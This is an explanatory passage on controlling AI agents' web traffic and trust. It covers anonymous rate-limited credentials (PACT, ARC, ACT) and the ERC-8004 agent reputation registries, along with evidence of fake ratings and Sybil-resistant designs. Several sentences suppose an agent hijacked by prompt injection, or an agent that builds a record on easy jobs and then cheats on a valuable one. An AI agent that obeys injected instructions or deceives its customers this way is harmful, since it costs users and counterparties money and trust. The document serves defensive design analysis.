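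Nora's privacy also depends on the list. If the ticket site trusts only the newspaper, it knows who vouched for her. A dishonest site could get the same result by listing the newspaper alongside 19 invented anchors. Schlesinger and colleagues say that browsers must be able to check that anchors are real, but they have not yet worked out how.

### Slowing one user behind a shared platform

Anonymous credentials could spare the innocent users who share an IP address with an abuser. Suppose again that 500 users of an agent platform share one address. In one hour, 499 of them each make 20 requests to a ticket site, and the other tries to make 50,000.

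Without credentials, the site receives 59,980 requests from one address. Suppose the platform vouches for each logged-in user, and each user gets a credential for 100 requests an hour. The abuser's first 100 requests succeed and the other 49,900 fail. The site handles 10,080 requests, and the 499 honest users notice no difference. The credentials do not reveal to the site which requests came from the same person.

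An Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential (ARC) lets a site grant each user 100 anonymous requests in a single exchange. Issuing 100 single-use tokens with blind signatures would do the same job but take a lot of data. For each request, the agent combines a secret in the credential with the site's name and a number from 1 to 100 to produce a random-looking tag. If the agent uses a number twice at the same site, the tag repeats and the site refuses the request. The site can't link tags made with different numbers to each other.

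Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT), the main option for PACT's credentials, hold a balance instead. The agent proves that its balance is high enough without revealing the amount, and the site returns a new credential with the updated balance. Cloudflare measured the resources that each of the three methods needs for 1,000 uses.

| | Blind RSA tokens | ARC | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exchanged to issue 1,000 uses | About 500 kilobytes | Under 1 kilobyte | Under 1 kilobyte |
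| Server time to issue them | 2.7 seconds | 1.3 milliseconds | 0.3 milliseconds |
| Server time to check each use | 0.04 milliseconds | 0.7 milliseconds | 1.8 milliseconds |
| Can an agent make several requests at once? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can a site cut off a user early? | No | No | Yes |

ACT's main advantage is that a site can respond to what a visitor does. The ticket site might subtract 1 credit for an ordinary request and 25 for a failed login. Someone guessing passwords would then get four guesses, while a customer who mistypes her password once would still have 75 credits. If the site is sure it is under attack, it can return no credential. But an agent has to wait for each replacement credential before it can make another request, so an honest agent that normally opens ten pages at once would slow down.

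These limits do little against harm that takes only a few requests, such as a purchase with a stolen card. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a similar system for bots and lists the drawbacks of anonymity. A site can't use the system to blocklist a particular bot or audit what that bot has done, and some patterns of abuse, such as trying stolen passwords on many accounts, become harder to detect.

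Anonymity also makes mistakes harder to correct. If a prompt injection takes over Nora's agent and her balance drops to zero, she can't ask the site to restore it, because the site can't identify her credential. She would have to redeem another endorsement and start again.

### Farmed, sold and borrowed tokens

An abuser could collect endorsements by opening many accounts, or buy them from people who do. Schlesinger and colleagues measure the potential damage as the total number of requests, X × E, where X is the number of requests an abuser can make before a site cuts off a credential and E is the number of endorsements the abuser has. In the ticket example, making 50,000 requests at 100 per credential would take 500 endorsements. If endorsements sold for 10 cents each, that would cost $50, which a ticket reseller could easily afford. But 50,000 password guesses at four per credential would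 take 12,500 endorsements and cost $1,250. Detecting abuse quickly is therefore as valuable as keeping endorsements scarce.

Keeping endorsements scarce conflicts with ordinary browsing. If each endorsement works only once, and Nora visits 30 new sites in a month that each run their own moderator, she needs 30 endorsements. An abuser with the same accounts could use all 30 at the ticket site and make 3,000 requests, 100 for each endorsement. Rescorla and Barnes would let each endorsement work once at every site. Nora would then need only one, and an abuser would get only 100 requests per endorsement at any one site. They note that the current MoLE draft may not allow this.

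To counter farming, the designers say that anchors should limit how many endorsements they give each person, and that moderators can stop trusting an anchor that is too generous. But a moderator can't see which anchor vouched for an abuser. Mozilla suggests that browsers send this information encrypted, so that a moderator would learn each anchor's overall share of the abuse but nothing about individual visitors. The design depends on this mechanism, but the part of the architecture draft that should explain it is still a placeholder. The missing mechanism also matters if somebody steals an anchor's signing key, since the thief could make unlimited endorsements that look like everyone else's.

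A critic writing at rud.is (2026) argues that farming will push PACT towards hardware attestation, in which a chip proves that the user's device is running approved software. Chips are harder to farm than email accounts. Mozilla opposes this approach because device makers would then decide which browsers and operating systems people could use. Google abandoned its proposal for hardware attestation, Web Environment Integrity, in 2023, but Apple has used the method for its Private Access Tokens since 2022. PACT doesn't require special hardware, but moderators choose their own anchors and could accept only those that do.

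The designers want to let users lend credentials to agents, because a user's balance falls if the agent misbehaves. This works less well if the user doesn't care about the credential. For example, someone who sells an endorsement from a spare account loses very little when the buyer abuses it.

An endorsement based on Nora's years as a subscriber is also weak evidence of what she, or somebody who has stolen her account, will do today. PACT partly addresses this by using the endorsement only to set a starting balance, which then depends on behaviour. The starting balance has to be the same for everyone, because a larger one for paying subscribers would reveal which kind of anchor they had used. Mozilla acknowledges that sites will in practice have to set it for the weakest anchor they accept. A site that accepts free email accounts must therefore treat a long-standing subscriber on her first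 visit as cautiously as someone with a free email account.

### Who can vouch, and who gets left out

PACT could give a few large companies more control over who can use the web. Almost everybody has an account with Google or Microsoft, so a site could cover most of its visitors by trusting those two and ignoring small anchors. The designers reply that any site can become an anchor, each moderator chooses its anchors, and each site chooses its moderator. A new anchor needs a moderator willing to try it, but doesn't need permission from a dominant company.

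Schlesinger and colleagues concede that large moderators will still have an advantage, because they see more behaviour and can apply one limit across more sites. Browser makers would also gain influence. To protect privacy, a browser may refuse to use endorsements from an anchor with so few users that each would stand out. That is sensible, but it would make it harder for a local library or a small agent company to vouch for its users. The three browsers in the announcement together have about 77% of the market, according to StatCounter figures that TechRadar cites.

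A person with no suitable account would have to solve a CAPTCHA, create an account or log in through another company, as many people do now. Mozilla says that PACT therefore won't lock anyone out. But if CAPTCHAs no longer stop bots, sites will have less reason to keep offering them once most visitors have credentials. As a small safeguard, Schlesinger and colleagues say browsers should sometimes decline to show a credential when a site doesn't require one, so that sites have to keep working for visitors without credentials. This wouldn't affect a site that requires them.

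Sites often block VPN users because abusers use VPNs too. Under PACT, a VPN company could vouch for its paying customers, and sites could limit each customer separately without finding out who they are.

### Personhood credentials

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose a stricter alternative in *Personhood credentials*. An issuer, such as a government, would check that each applicant is a real person and give each person only one credential. The holder could then use a different pseudonym at each site, and neither the issuer nor the sites could link these pseudonyms. This would make farming much harder than under PACT, where one person can collect endorsements from several anchors. It would also let a site ban someone permanently, because the person would return under the same pseudonym, whereas PACT hides whether two visits came from the same visitor. But people would need to prove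 that they are unique, perhaps with an identity document or a biometric scan, which would exclude some people and give issuers more power. A credential also shows only that a person obtained it, so the holder could still lend it, sell it or let an agent use it.

### How far the standards have got

Privacy Pass, the older technology, is a well-established system of single-use anonymous tokens. The IETF published its standards in 2024. Mozilla notes that Apple, Chrome and the search engine Kagi already use it, mostly where a few parties have agreed in advance whose tokens to accept. ARC is a draft of the IETF's Privacy Pass working group. In an IETF presentation, ACT's developers said that Cloudflare and Google were exploring using ACT to limit AI agents.

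PACT is at a much earlier stage. In December 2025, Trouton (2025), who works at Google, brought it to an anti-fraud group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards. Its designers met in London in May 2026 to settle open questions. The MoLE drafts followed on 6 July, but they are individual drafts that no working group has backed, and they expire on 7 January 2027. The IETF has created a mailing list to discuss them, which it described as "non-working group".

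Manic reported at the end of July that PACT was not yet live. The protocol draft still lacks most of its security analysis, and Schlesinger and colleagues warn that they may add or remove protocols. They have also not yet specified how anchors and moderators will replace their keys.

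## Public reputation registries for agents

A public registry shows everyone's ratings to everyone, whereas anonymous tokens let a site limit a visitor without publishing anything about the visitor's behavior. ERC-8004, a standard for registering and rating agents on public blockchains, is the first of its kind in wide use. It is meant to let agents hire one another, for example when a travel assistant needs a translation and has to choose among services it has never dealt with.

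A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep in identical copies. Anyone can add an entry by paying a fee, and nobody can change an old one unnoticed. Ethereum and similar blockchains also store and run programs. The ERC-8004 registries are such programs, so no company decides who may join or whose ratings appear. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) published the first draft of *ERC-8004* in August 2025. The registries went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and on BNB Chain, Base and other blockchains within two weeks.

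### Three registries

The identity registry gives each agent a number and a digital token that proves ownership. The token links to a file that describes the agent and lists its services. Shen, Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey *Web3 × AI Agents* (2025, updated 2026) that an owner can sell the token, and the agent's ratings go with it.

The reputation registry stores customer ratings, and the validation registry is for outside checks. An agent asks a validator to examine a piece of work, and the validator posts a result from 0 to 100. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a later draft, suggests that validators could repeat the work with their own money at stake, or check a cryptographic proof. But the agent picks the validator, so a good result means little unless the customer trusts that validator too. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no working validation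 registry on the three blockchains it studied up to 13 May 2026, which left customers with only the ratings.

### From one rating to a score

Suppose the travel assistant pays agent number 4217 for a translation and is satisfied with it.

1. The assistant calls a function named giveFeedback with the agent's number, a value of 96 and up to two labels, such as "quality". It can add a link to a file with more details, including proof of payment.
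2. The registry checks that the sender is not the agent's owner or an authorised manager. It does not ask for evidence that the job took place.
3. The registry stores the value and labels under the sender's blockchain address, a number that anyone's software can generate for free.
4. Another customer calls getSummary and names the agent, the reviewers it wants to count and, optionally, a label.
5. The registry returns the plain average of the matching ratings. If the agent already had ratings of 90 and 93, the average is now 93.

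There is no official score, because the result depends on which reviewers the customer names. The designers expected other services to work out which reviewers deserve trust, but Xiong and colleagues report that these services do not exist yet.

The later draft had limited ratings to between 0 and 100 and required the rated agent to sign a permission for each reviewer. The live version does neither. Dropping the permission has something to be said for it, since a dishonest agent could have withheld it from the customers it planned to cheat. Dropping the limit is harder to defend. The registry now accepts numbers as large as 10³⁸, positive or negative, so a single rating can move an average anywhere. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, the rating that changes the average to *t* is:

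(*n* + 1) × *t* − *n* × *m*

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero.

The designers left the scale open so that reviewers could also record response times or income. As a result, some averages mean very little. On Ethereum, for instance, some reviewers gave up to 5 points under the label "review" and others gave up to 100.

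### Who writes the ratings

Shen and colleagues counted 530,266 agent registrations on 16 blockchains and 505,567 ratings as of 1 September 2026. That is almost one rating per agent, but the ratings came from only 21,872 addresses, an average of 23 each. On Gnosis, one of the smaller blockchains, a single address wrote the entire reputation record.

The number of registrations is inflated too. On BNB Chain, 264,877 addresses registered little more than one agent each. Shen and colleagues think this is consistent with people using throwaway addresses to collect free cryptocurrency. On Avalanche, 54 addresses registered about 33 agents each. Limiting each address to a few registrations would stop the inflation on Avalanche but not on BNB Chain.

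Xiong and colleagues looked more closely at Ethereum, BNB Chain and Base. They collected every registration and rating up to 13 May and traced where each reviewer's address got its first funds, since a new address can't pay fees until somebody sends it currency. If several reviewers' first funds led back to the same source, the researchers flagged all of them as probable false identities. They then removed the flagged reviewers' ratings and counted the agents left with no ratings.

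| | Ethereum | BNB Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median fee for one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Cost of 1,000 ratings at that fee | $55 | $4.20 | $2.70 |

Across the three blockchains, about 28,400 of 34,461 rated agents lost every rating they had.

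Shared funding does not prove fraud, because honest customers who withdraw money from the same exchange, or use the same app, can also share a first funder. The flagged reviewers' behaviour is stronger evidence. On BNB Chain, 20 linked reviewers wrote 21,863 ratings of just 312 agents, about three-quarters of all ratings there, and 73% of those ratings were exactly 70. On Base, the researchers also traced 80 addresses to one operator. Each address gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 were never active again. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came with neither proof of payment nor a link to a task.

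The flagged ratings were not always favorable. Among agents that also had other ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9 on BNB Chain. Some reviewers may have wanted the registry to look active. If the two studies counted in the same way, registrations on BNB Chain rose from 90,145 to 324,450 between May and September, while the number of ratings grew by fewer than 200.

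One perfect rating is enough to lift the median agent's score above 90, so an attacker would rarely need 1,000. But there is little to steal so far. On Base, the median agent with traceable income had received 70 cents. Xiong and colleagues did not investigate whether any customer had lost money because of a false rating.

### Why an open registry attracts false identities

Douceur (2002) showed in *The Sybil Attack* that Sybil attacks are always possible without a logically centralised authority to certify identities, except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordination among participants.

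One way to check whether online identities belong to separate parties is to make each identity do an hour of heavy computing. But an attacker with 100 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant could pass as 100 participants, so the test works only if everyone has similar resources. It must also cover every identity at the same time, or the attacker could use the same machines for one identity after another. Letting existing members vouch for newcomers doesn't work either, because false identities can vouch for each other.

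Ethereum itself avoids this problem by giving participants who confirm transactions influence in proportion to the money they have deposited, so splitting a deposit among 1,000 addresses gives them no extra influence. A registry that averages ratings loses this protection, because one person with 1,000 addresses can post 1,000 ratings.

A certifying authority would have to make sure each party gets only one identity, and according to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, Douceur offered no way to do this. Personhood credentials are one attempt to solve this problem. They would have to apply to the people behind agents, since a company can have good reasons to run thousands of agents.

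Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms*, treated ratings as a network with links from reviewers to the parties they rate. A reputation function, the formula that turns these links into scores, is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links and gives nobody a special position. The plain average is one example. They proved that no symmetric function can resist false identities, apart from trivial ones such as giving everybody the same score. An attacker can build a copy of the whole network out of false identities. The copy of the best-rated agent has the same pattern of links as the original, so a symmetric function has to give it the same score.

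Cheng and Friedman set out conditions under which functions that start from a particular participant's point of view can resist this attack. If an airline counts only ratings from companies it knows, the copied network doesn't affect the result because it has no link to the airline. ERC-8004 already supports this because getSummary takes a list of reviewers. But most customers don't have such a list, and a new agent that no listed company has tried will have no score.

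### Why newcomers have to pay their dues

An agent that can easily get a new identity can also escape a bad record. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models this as a game in which many players meet repeatedly at random and can change their names whenever they like. Players have finite lives and sometimes make mistakes. They can still cooperate to a large degree if newcomers accept poor treatment from players with good reputations. The paper proves that no equilibrium (a set of strategies that each player is content to keep to) can sustain significantly more cooperation than this.

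A simple example shows why trusting newcomers fails. A translation agent makes $1 profit on an honest job, or $10 if it takes payment in advance and delivers nothing. Customers always report cheating, but a new identity is free. If customers treat newcomers like everyone else, the agent can make $10 on every job by cheating and then switching to a new identity.

Now suppose customers make every newcomer do *d* jobs without profit before they treat it normally. A cheat makes $10 once every *d* + 1 jobs, while an established honest agent makes $1 on each. If a new identity costs *c* dollars, honesty pays better when:

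(*d* + 1) × $1 > $10 − *c*

If identities are free, ten unpaid jobs are enough, because a cheat then makes $10 over 11 jobs and an honest agent makes $11. But every honest newcomer also has to do ten jobs for nothing. A registration fee of more than $9 would make the unpaid jobs unnecessary, but honest newcomers would have to pay it too.

AI agents make dues harder to collect. A waiting period would deter a person, but an operator can put 1,000 agents through it at once, so the dues have to require money or work. An operator can also pose as its own first customers, and on BNB Chain ten excellent ratings would cost it about four cents.

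*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes connecting an agent's identities on different blockchains and making penalties permanent, even if the agent later removes the connection. This would help only with agents that had connected their identities. Xiong and colleagues found that 629 of 173,473 agents declared identities on more than one blockchain. Among 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Chain and Base, the two scores were uncorrelated.

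### Deposits and proof of payment

A deposit can discourage cheating without making honest newcomers work for nothing. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that an agent put down a deposit before starting a job. If the customer doesn't object within a set period, the agent gets its deposit back along with the payment. A customer who objects must put down a matching deposit, and if software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides.

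In the translation example, a deposit of more than $9 would make cheating unprofitable, and honest agents would lose nothing. This assumes that the panel is honest and can recognise bad work, and that someone discovers problems in time. A mistranslated clause in a contract might go unnoticed for a year, and by then only the agent's reputation would suffer. Large deposits would also exclude small operators.

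Xiong and colleagues recommend that each rating refer to a payment or task that others can verify. This would work better against false complaints than against operators praising their own agents. An attacker would have to buy something from a rival before complaining about it, but an operator can pay its own agent from another address and lose only the transaction fee.

Money already circulates in this way on x402, a system that lets software pay for web services in digital dollars. Shen and colleagues examined 4 December 2025, when one x402 program on Base handled 2,544 payments worth $103,687. At least 42% of that was the same money moving from address to address, including a sum of $9,997 that halved at each step. So giving more weight to ratings backed by large payments would not stop an operator with some cash to circulate. A marketplace commission would make circulating it more expensive.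 At 5%, $10,000 of fake sales would cost $500.

Xiong and colleagues also suggest replacing the average with a median, which no single extreme rating can move far. But a median gives little protection against an attacker with many cheap identities. If an agent has 100 honest ratings of 60 and the maximum rating is 100, raising the average to 90 takes 300 false ratings, which cost $1.26 on BNB Chain. Raising the median above 90 takes only 101, which cost 42 cents. They also recommend capping the combined influence of reviewers with the same funder. This would be more useful, at least until attackers started funding each address from a different source.

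### Capping what false identities can take

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits how much money honest agents can lose to strangers, rather than trying to identify false ratings. Participants extend trust to each other in dollars, and a payment goes through only if chains of trust from the buyer to the seller can cover it.

Say that Nora's agent trusts a travel agency's agent for $10, and the agency's agent trusts a translator for $10. Nora's agent can then pay the translator up to $10. The money goes directly to the translator, and the system reserves $10 of trust on both links so that no other payment can use it. What happens next depends on the buyer's feedback:

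- If the buyer is satisfied, the system frees the reserved trust and adds a direct link from buyer to seller, worth the amount of the payment.
- If the buyer is neutral or doesn't respond, the system only frees the reserved trust.
- If the buyer complains, the reserved trust disappears permanently.

If honest participants extend a total of $20 of trust to an attacker's identities, they risk at most $20. The attacker can create 10,000 more identities that trust each other for millions of dollars, but every payment from an honest buyer still has to cross the links worth $20. A new seller gets its first trust by paying a non-refundable fee to a TrustRoot, a participant the system assumes is honest. A $10 fee buys $10 of trust, so a new false identity can't take more than it paid.

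Attackers could also pose as buyers and file false complaints to destroy trust between honest participants. AgentValve limits this damage by capping the length of the chains. If chains have at most four links, each dollar attackers pay to honest sellers lets them destroy at most $3 of that trust. Both limits held when Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype with up to 10,000 false identities on a network built from Ethereum transactions.

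The guarantee doesn't prevent patient fraud. A seller that completes fifty $20 jobs for different buyers gains $1,000 of trust, which it can then abuse. The TrustRoots also bring back a fairly small central authority of the sort Douceur considered necessary. AgentValve is expensive for small purchases. Approving a typical payment costs between 4 and 21 cents at Ethereum's prices, while Shen and colleagues found that the median x402 payment on Base was about a tenth of a cent. The limit also covers only payments, so it wouldn't stop an agent from copying a customer's files.

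### Authority that grows with reputation

Tomašev and colleagues propose graduated authority, in which an agent with little reputation faces spending caps and close supervision but gains freedom as its record improves. Cloudflare's planned trust bands would let websites do something similar with bots.

Graduated authority is a gentler way of making newcomers earn trust. In the translation example, customers could pay newcomers less than $1 in advance and the rest on delivery. A newcomer would then gain less by cheating than by doing the job, and could earn money from its first day.

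But graduated authority only works if reputation is hard to fake. With today's ERC-8004 ratings, an operator could buy its way past the early limits for a few cents. An agent can also earn a good record honestly on easy jobs and then cheat on a valuable one. Tomašev and colleagues warn about agents that take only simple, low-risk tasks, and suggest replacing the single score with separate signed credentials for different skills. A record of translating menus would then not qualify an agent to translate contracts.

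They also want an agent's permissions, including any it has passed to other agents, to end automatically if its reputation suddenly drops. This could stop a hijacked agent before a person noticed the problem. But a competitor could abuse it by posting a false rating, which costs less than half a cent on BNB Chain or Base, to cut off an agent in the middle of a job. An automatic cut-off would be safer if it required evidence that the customer could check, such as a signed record of a forbidden payment.

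### Old ratings, new model

A developer in the *ERC-8004* discussion forum pointed out that the language model behind an agent is not part of the agent's signature. As with certificates, an operator can change the model and keep the agent's name, but here the agent also keeps its ratings.

Some ratings remain useful after an agent's model is replaced. Customer reports that the operator gives refunds and describes its services accurately are mainly about the operator, which is still the same unless someone has bought the agent. Ratings of translation quality and evidence that the agent resists prompt injection are about the old model and may be of little help in judging the new one.

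Suppose an agent completed 1,000 jobs without a failure before its model changed, and has completed ten without a failure since. Its record suggests that the old model failed less than about 0.3% of the time, but is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% for the new one. An average over all 1,010 ratings would hide this difference. The getSummary function can't filter by date, so a customer who knows when the model changed has to download the individual ratings and sort them itself. A better registry would record each declared model change and show the ratings since then separately. Customers could also lower an agent's spending cap until it had a new record, though both measures depend on the operator disclosing the change.

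AgentValve's limit doesn't depend on predicting how an agent will behave, so it would still apply if an operator changed the agent's model without telling anyone. If the new model made a reliable agent dishonest, other participants could lose no more than the total trust leading to that agent at the time, though this total would be largest for the agents with the best records.
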